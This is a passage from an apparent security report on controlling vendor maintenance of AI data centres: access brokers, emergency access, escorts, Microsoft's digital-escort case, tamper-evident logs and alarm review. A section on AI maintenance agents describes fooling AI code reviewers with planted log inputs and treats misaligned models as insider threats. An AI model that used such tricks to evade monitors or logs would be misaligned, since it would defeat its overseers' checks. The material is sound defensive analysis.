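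MA-4(7), another optional addition, requires the operator to verify the disconnection. Tenable's *MA 4(7)* explains that the aim is to ensure remote connections have ended and are "no longer available for use", which is a stricter test than checking whether anybody is currently connected. The operator can test this by trying the expired credential from outside and comparing the broker's list of open routes with its list of open tickets. The operator should close the ticket only after the disconnection passes this test.

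### What the hours leave out

An invented example shows how much just-in-time access can reduce exposure. An operator has 60 vendor accounts with standing access, each usable for all 8,760 hours of the year, for a total of 525,600 account-hours. The vendors do 400 three-hour jobs that year. If the operator opened access only for those jobs, the total would fall to 1,200 account-hours, about 0.2% of the original.

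Just-in-time access reduces exposure by removing access while accounts are idle. Each account is in use for an average of 20 hours a year, so for more than 99% of the year only someone who has stolen it would have a use for it. Just-in-time access is therefore very effective against a thief who finds an old password and tries it at a random time.

Limiting access to approved sessions does much less against a dishonest engineer, who can do harm during an approved job, and the 1,200 hours of approved work are the same under both arrangements. An attacker who controls an honest engineer's laptop can also wait for the next session. The risk of theft therefore falls by less than a factor of 438, but how much less can't be calculated from this example.

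Account-hours also count an hour with a cooling monitor the same as an hour with the storage system, though only the storage engineer could copy a checkpoint. The total omits the newly added broker and approvers' accounts, which are available all year. An attacker who takes over an approver's account can approve their own request.

The 1,200-hour total also depends on every session closing on time. If 5% of the 400 jobs left access open by mistake, and the operator found each mistake after 15 days on average, those 20 jobs would add 7,200 hours, six times the planned total. An operator that has introduced just-in-time access would therefore gain more from confirming that access has ended than from shortening three-hour sessions to two.

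Approving each job takes the operator's staff time. Four hundred jobs a year is slightly more than one approval a day, which a small team could examine properly. A very large cluster with many remote repairs a day might need approvers on every shift. Approvers who have too little time to read each ticket will start approving everything.

### Approving a cloud provider's access

A developer that rents its machines doesn't control the broker, because the cloud company runs it, but some providers let customers approve certain sessions. Microsoft does this through a product called Customer Lockbox. As Microsoft describes the process for a data service it sells to energy companies, its engineers first try to solve the problem with standard tools and measurements. If they need more access, they apply through an internal just-in-time portal, which checks their permission level, requires multi-factor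 authentication and obtains approval from other Microsoft staff. Microsoft asks the customer for approval only after these steps.

On Azure, Microsoft emails the customer's designated approvers, who may be the subscription's owner, a global administrator or someone with a dedicated approver role. According to Microsoft's documentation, the activity log records when a request is created, approved, denied or allowed to expire. For the version of Customer Lockbox used with Microsoft's office software, *Manage Customer Lockbox requests* lists the service name, start time and duration among the details an approver can see. Those three facts are not enough to judge a repair, so the approver should compare the request with the support ticket.

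Microsoft does not send an approval request in emergencies that fall outside its standard procedures. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, adds that Microsoft can bypass the product for legal reasons and that some Azure services don't support it. Approval therefore offers little protection against a government that can compel the provider to hand over data.

Coverage of AI features varies between Microsoft's products, so customers have to check each service they use. The office version covers all interactions with the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. On Power Platform, Microsoft's toolkit for building business applications, features that run on Azure OpenAI Service are excluded unless their documentation states otherwise.

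Google Cloud's equivalent, Access Approval, requests a customer's explicit approval before Google's staff view that customer's content. It does not cover access by Google's automated systems.

For an AI developer, Lockbox's biggest limitation is that it covers only access to customer data. Directions on Microsoft notes that most of Microsoft's support and operations work doesn't require such access, so a technician could presumably replace a part or update a BMC without the tenant receiving a request. The tenant would need a contract that gives it notice of hardware work on its machines, or technical protection that stops the provider from reading the weights.

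### Access without approval in an emergency

Every approval system needs an emergency route, because approvers can be unreachable and the broker can fail. Operators often call this "break-glass" access. It is typically a sealed account that bypasses normal approval, sets off an alarm when used and expires within hours.

The operator should define in advance what counts as an emergency. A danger to people qualifies, and a storage failure that has stopped the whole cluster may qualify, but a single broken server rarely does if the cluster has spares. In its text on two-person control, which the SL5 draft (Thiergart et al.) reproduces, NIST tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Even in an emergency, the engineer should get only the access needed to deal with it, so a contractor shutting off a leaking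 coolant pipe should not get a login to the storage system.

A session can skip approval and still keep the other controls. The engineer can prove their identity, connect through the broker if it is working, and leave a record. If the broker has failed, the operator's own staff can open a temporary connection and stay on the line until they have closed it.

Someone who took no part in the work should review each use of emergency access, preferably the next working day. The reviewer should establish whether the situation met the definition of an emergency, why normal approval was too slow, what the engineer did and whether the access has been removed. The operator then replaces the emergency credential, since at least one more person now knows it. The reviewer should also count the uses, because each may look reasonable on its own. If the same vendor needs emergency access every month, the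 operator probably has too few approvers at night.

Lockbox's emergency exception is harder to review, because the provider decides what counts as an emergency and the customer may have no record of the session. A large developer could negotiate a contract that requires the provider to report each emergency access within a day, including the reason and the engineer's commands, but a small tenant will probably have to accept the standard terms.

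### What AI developers say they do

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar process for the company's own researchers and developers. A service called AccessManager sends each access request to approvers chosen by policy. Storage that contains model weights requires approval from more than one person, and permission to use sensitive resources expires unless someone renews it. These rules would suit vendors too.

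*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay from 2026, cites a risk report that Anthropic published that February. The report says Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave its network. The first measure would stop a vendor's engineer from running an unapproved tool, and the second would slow the copying of weights. Anthropic enforces the speed limit in its network, whereas RAND's SL4 requires it in hardware. The essay finds less public detail about OpenAI's current measures, and puts the leading developers at roughly SL3 overall. These are mostly companies' descriptions of their own defences, and they do not show how an outside repair engineer gets or loses a login.

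The same essay reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group of users reached Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. They did so on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its limited release of the model. The case involved use of the model rather than a repair, and the essay does not claim that the group obtained the weights or control of the machines.

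The case is still relevant to maintenance because people used access that the developer had granted to someone else. Identity checks on each session and short-lived credentials are meant to prevent this. The essay does not explain how the group got the contractor's access, so readers cannot tell whether those measures would have stopped them. The measures would have done little, for example, if an authorised worker had deliberately let the group in.

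### Ruling out remote sessions altogether

The SL5 draft requires much stricter isolation than any broker provides. Its protected network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues include no maintenance control in this version and do not discuss remote repairs, but a vendor's engineer could not log in from their own office without a connection that the draft prohibits. The ban leaves outside attackers with no broker to target and makes useless any stolen vendor password that would work only from outside.

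The draft does not estimate the drawbacks of this, the most obvious of which is delay. In the invented example, 400 remote jobs would become 400 visits, and a three-hour diagnosis might take a day or more with travel. The visits would average slightly more than one a day, so the busiest vendors could station engineers at the site permanently. Bringing in a specialist would be harder if the only one who understands a rare fault lives on another continent.

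Even asking the vendor for advice would be awkward, because the draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls in the protected areas. A technician could not show the vendor a faulty board by video. Staff would have to leave the room to phone the vendor, or take a diagnostic file out after checking that it contains nothing secret. Inside the enclaves that hold the weights, all code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs, so an engineer would have to wait for both before running even a ten-line script to test a theory.

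Two arrangements could recover some of the lost speed. The protected network may include offices in other cities, joined to the data centre by encrypted links, if those offices meet the same physical standards as the data centre. A vendor's engineer could work under escort at the nearest one, though the enclaves' restrictions would still apply. The developer could also keep an identical machine, with no protected data on it, outside the air gap. Vendors could log in to that machine remotely and try to reproduce the fault. This would work for many firmware bugs, but not for faults that appear only under a full training load, such as the slow data loading on the Korean cluster.

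The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to. A developer that relies on remote support would have to replace it in that time by training its own staff and arranging for vendors to work on site. Developers would be safer securing the right to on-site engineers in their support contracts now, because a supplier has little reason to offer good terms once its accelerators are installed.

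## Supervising vendors while they work

A vendor's engineer can still do harm during an approved session, so an operator can have a trusted person watch the work live and stop it if necessary.

On site, an escort meets the technician at the door, stays with them at the rack and sees them out. The escort watches for things no software log would record, such as the technician pocketing a drive or plugging a small device into a port. In a remote session, the escort follows the engineer's screen and can cut the connection, but has little time to react because a command runs as soon as the engineer presses Enter.

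The operator can avoid this problem by giving the engineer no login. The engineer explains the fault and sends commands, and nothing runs until the escort enters it. But if the escort pastes in a 300-line script they don't understand, the vendor still controls the system through them.

Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies it to both places and commands. Two authorised people must be present in a protected area at all times, and two must approve the most sensitive commands. The draft suggests enforcing the approval rule with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither person can use it alone. For operations on model weights, at least one of the two must hold the top clearance, SenL-5. NIST's text on the control recommends rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

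All these arrangements depend on the person watching being able to understand the work and stop it. An escort who can't tell a memory module from a drive won't notice if a vendor leaves the building with the wrong part. An escort who does notice needs the authority to stop the job immediately, and assurance that they won't be penalized if a false alarm causes an hour of downtime. NIST's guidance on maintenance at government sites requires escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department illustrates the problems that can arise when escorts are cleared but lack the technical knowledge.

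### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Department of Defense's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere also did this work. The systems held the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations.

The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this data. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with the government, said officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He rejected the idea because he thought the labour would make moving to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to supervise its foreign engineers. It began using escorts around 2016, finding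 them first through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin and later through staffing companies.

When a Microsoft product needed support, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the task, which might be updating a firewall, installing a bug fix or reading logs to find a fault. The engineer then sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the government's system with little inspection.

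One of the staffing companies, Insight Global, advertised escort jobs at $18 to $28 an hour. The main requirement was a secret clearance, while specific technical skills were listed as preferable. Many of the escorts were former military personnel with a clearance but little coding experience.

One escort said that Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. That is between 4 and 20 per escort, not counting work with engineers in other countries, so lack of time was probably a smaller problem than lack of knowledge. The escort said the team could not tell whether the commands were harmless and had to trust that they were. The escort expected that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

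Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would not recognise a harmful script with an innocent name, but thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems this way. In his view, escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and they also provided a witness and a recording. Those are real benefits, but a pasted command can also copy data, so an escort who cannot understand the command cannot reliably protect the data either.

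Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and in the commands they used. It said automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox provided further protection. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the escort system, called the remaining risk minimal, citing audit logs among other safeguards. Good automated checks could catch some of what an escort misses, but outsiders cannot judge how good Microsoft's were. When asked how Lockbox worked, the company would say only that an employee in the United States reviewed requests.

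Better escorts might not have cost much. Fifty people working 2,080 hours a year at $18 to $28 an hour earn $1.9 million to $2.9 million in total. Tripling their pay would have added at most about $6 million a year, while Microsoft's federal cloud business was worth billions of dollars. This estimate covers only wages at one contractor, and engineers with clearances may be hard to find at any price. But Crowley objected to the cost of replacing the foreign engineers and did not argue that skilled supervisors would be too expensive.

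Checking a repair usually takes less knowledge than working one out, so an escort can supervise a vendor's engineer without being able to do the engineer's job. This answers the objection that anyone who fully understood the work could do it without the vendor. Erickson said only the people who worked on Microsoft's underlying services knew how to fix them, but an escort who knows storage systems can ask what each command does, look it up in the manual and refuse any script the engineer can't explain. No escort could do this for every product in a large cloud, and the Insight Global escort said the variety of work made adequate training impossible. An AI data centre could assign escorts by field, with a network specialist watching network repairs and a storage specialist watching storage repairs.

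### What the security plan left out

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts in its security plan. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan, dated 28 February 2025, and found several paragraphs on "Escorted Access" about two-thirds of the way through. According to these paragraphs, a screened operator would accompany unscreened staff who requested access. The plan did not mention foreign engineers or Microsoft's operations in China, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company.

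The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency, accepted the plan. Kratos, an outside assessor paid by Microsoft, carried out the annual assessments. A former Microsoft employee said the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. Kratos strongly denied this and said an independent body had audited its impartiality. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials.

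DISA also missed a direct warning. Tom Schiller, who had briefly worked for Insight Global, complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three others under oath, then closed the case that August and referred it to the agency's management. When ProPublica asked about the escorts the next year, a DISA spokesperson at first couldn't find anyone who had heard of them.

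Microsoft paid everyone who supervised the work, directly or through a contractor, so the department had no supervisor of its own. A developer that rents machines from a cloud company could be in the same position. It should ask where the provider's engineers connect from, who employs their escorts, and what an escort must know before supervising a repair. It should also watch a real session before signing a contract, because a security plan can describe the escorts accurately without showing whether they understand the work.

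### From better escorts to a ban

Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that China-based engineering teams would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. It then told ProPublica it was taking similar steps for a separate government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, where digital escorts had also supervised engineers in China. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for US federal contracts. Google said it had no digital escorts and that its staff met the government's requirements on location, citizenship and clearance. If Google's statement is accurate, a large cloud company can do this work without escorts, though Google's statement didn't include the cost.

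Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain his department's systems. In August, however, the department said escorted foreign engineers with "view-only" access might still be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country. The view-only limit alone would have changed little, since DISA had already described escorted experts as advisers with no hands-on access. An engineer who can only view a screen can still persuade an escort to run a harmful command.

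That month, Hegseth also announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme, and an investigation into whether the company's employees in China had compromised national security.

The Pentagon issued new rules in September 2025. According to ProPublica, they allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud and require escorts to be technically qualified in the particular system or code involved. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the engineer, including their countries of origin, and record the commands and changed settings. The qualification rule addresses the original failure most directly, because it requires the escort to understand the work. Its effect will depend on who decides whether an escort is qualified. If the vendor decides, it would appear to comply by giving the assurance Insight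 Global already gave, that it assessed its recruits' technical skills.

Congress then made part of the policy law in the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Section 1692 bars certain people from the department's cloud even when a US citizen supervises them, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors.

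Published accounts differ on who is banned. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain nations. The difference matters for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Shanghai, so a contractor would need to check the statute.

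The ban also covers receiving information, according to GovWin IQ's summary. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), an earlier House proposal by Representative Elise Stefanik on the same subject, lists kinds of such information, including system configurations, network architecture and access logs. A vendor's engineer could learn all of these from a shared screen without typing anything. For an AI cluster, the escort should therefore show only the windows the repair requires.

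An engineer in an allied country could still take a bribe, so everyone the ban leaves in place needs competent supervision.

No published report has shown that the escorted engineers stole data or planted malicious code, but this is only weak evidence that none did, because the escorts could not have recognised many kinds of attack. The law required the defense secretary to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. In July 2026, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

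### Escort hours under the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with SenL-5 clearance enter protected areas without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one clearance level below, would need a SenL-5 holder with them at all times, and the developer would have to log everything the escorted people did.

The first section's estimate of about 8 server repairs a day on a 100,000-GPU cluster, or 21 a day in a bad month, gives a rough idea of how many escorts are needed. The table assumes that vendors' technicians make all these repairs, that each repair takes two hours including entry and exit, and that a full-time escort works 1,800 hours a year. If another authorised person is already in the area, one escort per technician may satisfy the two-person rule. Otherwise, each visit requires two SenL-5 holders.

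| Repairs a day | Escorts per visit | Escort hours a day | Full-time escorts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 6.5 |
| 21 | 1 | 42 | 8.5 |
| 21 | 2 | 84 | 17 |

The totals leave out cooling, storage and network repairs, as well as time spent waiting for a technician. They also assume repairs are spread evenly through the day. Keeping two escorts on duty around the clock would take 17,520 hours a year, or about ten full-time people, even if nothing broke. A developer with enough spare servers could avoid much of this staffing by leaving ordinary repairs for the day shift.

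Ten extra salaries are a tiny expense for a cluster this size. Finding the escorts is harder, because the developer would have to take custodians of the weights away from their own work or give its highest clearance to more people, each of whom could then enter without an escort. It could reduce the number of escorts needed by giving SenL-5 clearance to a few permanent on-site vendor technicians, so that they could work unescorted.

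The escort rule requires a clearance but no technical knowledge. A custodian who knows how to protect the weights may be unable to tell whether a technician is repairing a coolant pump correctly. The developer could fix this by adopting the Pentagon's September requirement that escorts be qualified in the system they supervise, or by pairing the custodian with an engineer who knows the equipment.

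### When the maintainer is an AI agent

A vendor could also assign a repair to an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to read error logs, choose commands and run them. Suppose the agent runs one command a second and a human escort needs ten seconds to read and judge each one. The escort would need 100 minutes to check a ten-minute repair, so the agent would finish long before the escort had reviewed all its commands.

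Slowing the agent to the escort's pace would be acceptable for a single broken server if the cluster has spares. When a fault has stopped the whole cluster, reviewing the repair before it starts would be better. The agent could read logs freely but would have to submit a plan of its proposed changes. Once a qualified person approved the plan, the access broker would allow only the commands in it and end the session if the agent tried any others. If the first fix failed, the agent would need fresh approval, so this works best for faults with a known remedy.

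The SL5 draft is stricter than this around the weights. It requires all code there to be tested and signed, and it bans interactive coding, so an agent would be unable to improvise a repair. For AI-run research, Thiergart and colleagues allow unreviewed code to run with limited privileges in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. A vendor's agent could develop and test a fix in a similar environment.

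A second AI system could watch the agent at full speed, but an attacker might fool both. The draft warns that malicious code can contain inputs designed to deceive AI code reviewers, and that current defences are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. An attacker could plant such an input in an error log that both systems read. Two copies of the same model might also make the same mistake, so their agreement should not count as two-person control. An AI watcher would be more useful for pausing suspicious commands until a person examines them. The draft describes a similar process for incoming data, where automated systems quarantine suspicious material and people review all or a sample of it.

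Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a form of insider threat, but Version 0.1 contains no measures specific to such models. A vendor may also change the model behind its agent between visits. The contract should require notice of each change, and the operator should limit the changed model to reading logs and proposing repairs until its own engineers have tested it.

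## Recording maintenance and checking the record

An escort has to judge each command as it happens, but a good record lets someone who wasn't there check the work afterwards, with more time and perhaps more knowledge of the equipment. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how investigators use such logs to reconstruct attacks, find hidden activity and trace faults to their causes. After an honest mistake, engineers can also use the record to see what the vendor changed and reverse it.

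### What the record should contain

The basic rule, control MA-2 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), requires operators to document repairs and review the records. NIST suggests recording the date and time, the work done, who did it, the escort's name and any components removed or replaced, but each operator decides on the final list. An earlier wording, in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-2 Controlled Maintenance*, adds the identification numbers of parts "if applicable". These numbers are essential in an AI data centre, because without a serial number nobody can show that the drive removed from a server is the one later destroyed.

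NIST's list is too short for investigating a theft. It allows a group's name in place of a person's, and it leaves out the worker's employer, the approval, the individual commands and the person who accepted the result. The table shows a fuller record for the faulty storage controller in the earlier example.

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Person and employer | Named engineer, employed by the vendor's subcontractor | Nobody can check the engineer against the vetted list |
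| Approval | Ticket number, approver, access from two until five | A reviewer cannot tell what the job allowed |
| Machine | Serial number and rack position | The work could have been on another controller |
| Actions | Every command and its result, or serial numbers of parts removed and fitted | A copied file looks the same as a restarted process |
| Changes | Settings and firmware version before and after | Engineers cannot reverse a bad repair |
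| Acceptance | Operator's engineer who tested the controller and returned it to service | Nobody is responsible for a repair that failed |

The record should also name the escort and give the engineer's location, much as the Pentagon now requires for foreign engineers. Whoever accepts the work should confirm that it left the security settings intact, since MA-2 requires operators to check that any affected protections still function. Aircraft repair has a stricter form of acceptance, a signed release, which the section on banking and aviation covers.

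An access broker makes it harder to record who did what. The storage controller receives every command from the broker's administrator account, so the controller's log attributes all vendors' work to one user. NIST describes a similar problem with requests that pass between organisations, where the first system often records the person's identity and later ones record only that the request came from someone authorised. The operator can solve this by giving each session a number that appears in both the broker's log and the controller's.

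NIST also has an optional control, AU-14, for recording whole sessions, including keystrokes and file transfers. NIST advises organisations to use it only in well-defined situations, because recording can slow the system and intrude on privacy. A vendor's session on a system that holds model weights should qualify. The broker can make the recording, which avoids adding work to the servers.

Logging everything on a large cluster is impractical. Guo and colleagues warn in a 2025 draft that parallel jobs can log the same event many times and that the volume can slow the system. They give logging priority to the management zone, then the access zone, and finally storage and computing. That order suits researchers' jobs but not vendors' repairs, because a vendor's storage engineer may be able to read checkpoints. Vendor sessions produce a tiny share of a cluster's log entries, so the operator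 can log them fully in every zone.

### Protecting the log from the people it records

An engineer with administrator rights on a machine can usually delete the log stored there, so the first protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate system that the engineer cannot reach. That system should be append-only, meaning that anyone adding new entries cannot change or remove old ones. NIST's options for protecting logs include hardware that can be written only once, a rule that two people must approve any deletion, and a different operating system for the log store, so that one software flaw does not expose both machines.

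Most of these protections are optional. The moderate baseline in the 2025 draft includes a general duty to protect logs and a limit on who may manage them, but not separate storage, write-once hardware, cryptographic protection or two-person deletion. An operator could therefore meet the baseline and still keep a vendor's log on the machine the vendor is repairing.

Central storage can also fail. Guo and colleagues point out that servers without disks cannot hold their log entries until the log system recovers. An attacker might cause such an outage, so the broker should refuse new vendor sessions while logging is down, except in an emergency.

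Hash chains help when someone does manage to alter the log. A hash function turns a record of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same one. In a hash chain, each new value depends on the one before it. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a design for logs on smart devices, uses this formula:

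hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(lᵢ))

Here lᵢ is a log entry, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and hᵢ is the chain value after that entry. The chain begins from an agreed value, h₀.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses small numbers. Each entry has an invented hash below 97. Each new chain value is the remainder when 31 times the previous value, plus the entry's hash, is divided by 97. The starting value is 10 and the first entry's hash is 41, so the first step gives 31 × 10 + 41 = 351, which leaves a remainder of 60.

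| Entry | Hash | Original chain value | Chain value if entry 2 is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer connects to the storage controller | 41 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Engineer copies a checkpoint | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| 3. Engineer disconnects | 68 | 55 | 73 |

Suppose the engineer later replaces entry 2 with "reads error counters", which has a hash of 52. If they leave the stored chain values alone, a checker calculates 69 for the second entry but finds 34 in the log, which reveals the change. If they recalculate every value, the log is consistent again, but its final value is now 73. Only someone who kept the original final value, 55, somewhere else can detect the forgery.

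Cutting entries off the end is even easier. Without entry 3, the chain ends at 34 and passes every internal check. To catch this, *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI tools used in biology, lets the checker compare the log with a latest hash and an entry count stored elsewhere. In its current release, the same administrator controls the log and the checker, so the chain cannot expose that administrator's rewrites.

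A hash chain can also break without tampering if two programs write at the same moment and both build on the same previous hash. *enclawed* (2026), security software for AI assistants, prevents this by queuing new entries. A data centre where many systems write to one log would need something similar, because frequent false alarms would soon lead staff to ignore the warnings.

The outside copy protects only log entries made before the operator last sent it. If copies go out once a day, an attacker who controls the log can rewrite everything recorded since the last one. The broker should send the latest chain value every few minutes during a vendor session and again when the session ends. Under the design in *Accountability of Things*, the outside party receives only hashes and timestamps, so an auditor could hold the copy without being able to read the log.

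An older method, by Schneier and Kelsey, protects entries that have not yet left the machine. As *EmLog* (2017) describes it, the logging machine and a trusted checker share a secret key. The machine uses the key to mark each entry with a code, then replaces the key with its hash. An attacker who later takes over the machine cannot work backwards to the earlier keys. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) confirms that the attacker cannot change entries from before the break-in. The attacker can still write false entries afterwards. Operators should also be wary of newer variants, since *EmLog* reports that attacks on three later schemes let an attacker recover secret keys and forge logs.

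A cloud company usually runs the log of its own work, including the work its tenants want to check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects its logs with hashes but requires customers to trust Amazon, which doesn't help a customer in a dispute with Amazon. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, arranges the hashes in a tree, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only about 20 hashes. A cloud company could use such a tree to prove to a tenant that the log includes a particular repair, without revealing other tenants' entries. An independent party would still have to hold the hash at the top of the tree.

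None of these methods helps with an event that nobody logged. A technician who plugs a device into a server, or an engineer who reaches a BMC without going through the broker, may leave no log entry. A hash chain also doesn't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

### Matching the record to the machine

To find missing or false entries, the operator has to compare the log with evidence from other sources. Someone who neither approved nor did the maintenance should be responsible for this comparison, which has three stages.

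First, the reviewer matches tickets to sessions. Every session should have an approved ticket for the same person, machine and hours. A session without a ticket may mean someone used a stolen credential or an old route is still open. A ticket without a session may only mean the vendor cancelled, but the missing session is more worrying if the fault has disappeared, because somebody must have fixed it. For visits, the reviewer compares tickets with badge records. NIST recommends combining login and building records, which would expose a login at a console inside the building using the account of a technician who had already left.

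The reviewer then matches sessions to changes. In the storage example, the ticket allowed the engineer to read error counters and restart a process. If a settings file changed during the session, the reviewer looks for the command that changed it and for the approver's permission to run it. For on-site work, the serial numbers of the parts removed and fitted should match the stockroom's records.

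Finally, the reviewer compares the recorded changes with the machine itself. This requires a list of the firmware, software, settings and parts the machine had before the repair. Applying the recorded changes to that list gives the state the machine should be in now. The operator then measures its actual state, preferably through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a machine about what it is running. If the controller's firmware has changed and the change doesn't match any recorded session, someone has probably found a way in that bypasses the log. This comparison is the most valuable of the three because it can reveal tampering even if the attacker controlled every log entry.

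It cannot reveal theft, however, because copying a checkpoint does not change the controller. To detect theft, the reviewer has to compare the amount of data that left the system with the amount the job needed. Reading error counters, for example, should not require sending out 200 gigabytes.

Most mismatches will have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped ticket number, a duplicate entry or two clocks that disagree by a few minutes. Synchronizing the clocks prevents some of them. For the rest, the investigator should save the logs, take the machine out of service if it can reach weights, and ask the approver and the engineer separately what happened. A mismatch that nobody can explain should stay open, because closing it as a clerical error would hide the cases the comparison is meant to find.

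Guo and Tomlinson argue that traditional audits, which examine a system at single points in time, do not suit AI data centres, where hardware can fail every hour. They call for automatic, real-time logging that can produce detailed reports on administrative access without slowing computation. Software can do most of the matching described here, so people need to examine only the mismatches.

### Logs that cloud providers show their customers

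A tenant can match tickets to sessions only if the cloud company discloses the sessions. Google discloses some of them through Access Transparency. eWeek's *New 'Transparency' Logs Tell Customers When Google Accesses Cloud Data* (2018) reports that the product became generally available for six services in September 2018. Google Cloud says each log entry records the resource, the action, the time, the reason and details about who acted. Customers can feed these entries into their own monitoring software.

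The sample entry in Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* records access to Cloud Storage by a Google LLC engineering employee who was in Canada but whose office is in the United States. The listed reason is a support request from the customer, with its case number. The customer can check that number against its own tickets and question any entry without a matching ticket. It can also check whether the engineer connected from a country its contract rules out.

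Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five kinds of access that produce no entry. The first is access that the law forbids Google from disclosing to the customer. The second is access that the customer gave Google's staff through the customer's own permission settings, which a different log records if the customer has switched that log on. The third is access that does not target customer data, such as a query about the average size of records across many customers. The fourth is access to resource names, such as those of storage buckets and virtual machines. The fifth is access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code must first pass a security and privacy review by several people.

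Two of these exclusions matter a great deal for AI. Like Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, the log covers only access to customer data. It presumably leaves out hardware repairs, so the tenant still needs a contract that gives it a record of them. The log also excludes automated systems, so the tenant has to trust Google's code review. This exclusion is reasonable for routine operations, since logging every automatic disk check would bury the useful entries, but a malicious code change that passed review could read data without appearing in the log. The tenant should also confirm that the log is on, because Google Cloud's *Cloud provider access management documentation* treats enabling it as a separate step.

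### Why most alarms are false

Software can also search session records for suspicious behaviour. This is difficult because attacks are rare, so most of the sessions it flags may be honest, just as background checks flag many honest technicians. Suppose vendors hold 50,000 sessions in a year, 5 of which are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would raise about 500 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

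The detector is still useful. Checking about 504 alarms a year at half an hour each takes 252 hours, while checking all 50,000 sessions would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 14 full-time reviewers. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row will dismiss the real one too. An alarm alone is also not a good reason to ban a technician. Even if reviewers handle every alarm correctly, the detector has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five attacks, assuming each detection is independent.

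Narrower permissions improve these numbers considerably. Suppose 40,000 of the sessions can only read error counters and cannot reach weights or change anything. The operator can then use the detector on just the other 10,000, since all five attackers would need one of those sessions to do serious harm. A list of permitted commands helps further. Engineers have few innocent reasons to attempt a forbidden command, so the detector can flag refused commands instead of vaguely unusual behaviour. The last row of the table shows the result if this reduces false alarms to 0.1% of honest sessions.

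| Sessions covered | False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms, on average | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 that could do serious harm | 1% | 100 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| The same 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of attacks in every case. That is optimistic for the last row, since a careful attacker may do harm using only permitted commands. The table also omits some of the benefit of narrower permissions, because the broker blocks forbidden commands as well as reporting them.

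### Making sure someone reads the record

A former Microsoft executive said the risk from the company's foreign engineers was minimal, partly because of audit logs. Logs reduce risk only if someone reads them, and a rule requiring review is poor evidence that it happens. NIST's general control on log review, AU-6, covers remote maintenance but lets each organisation decide how often to review logs. A stricter addition, MA-4(1), requires operators to review remote maintenance sessions for unusual behaviour, but the 2025 draft leaves it off the moderate-baseline list.

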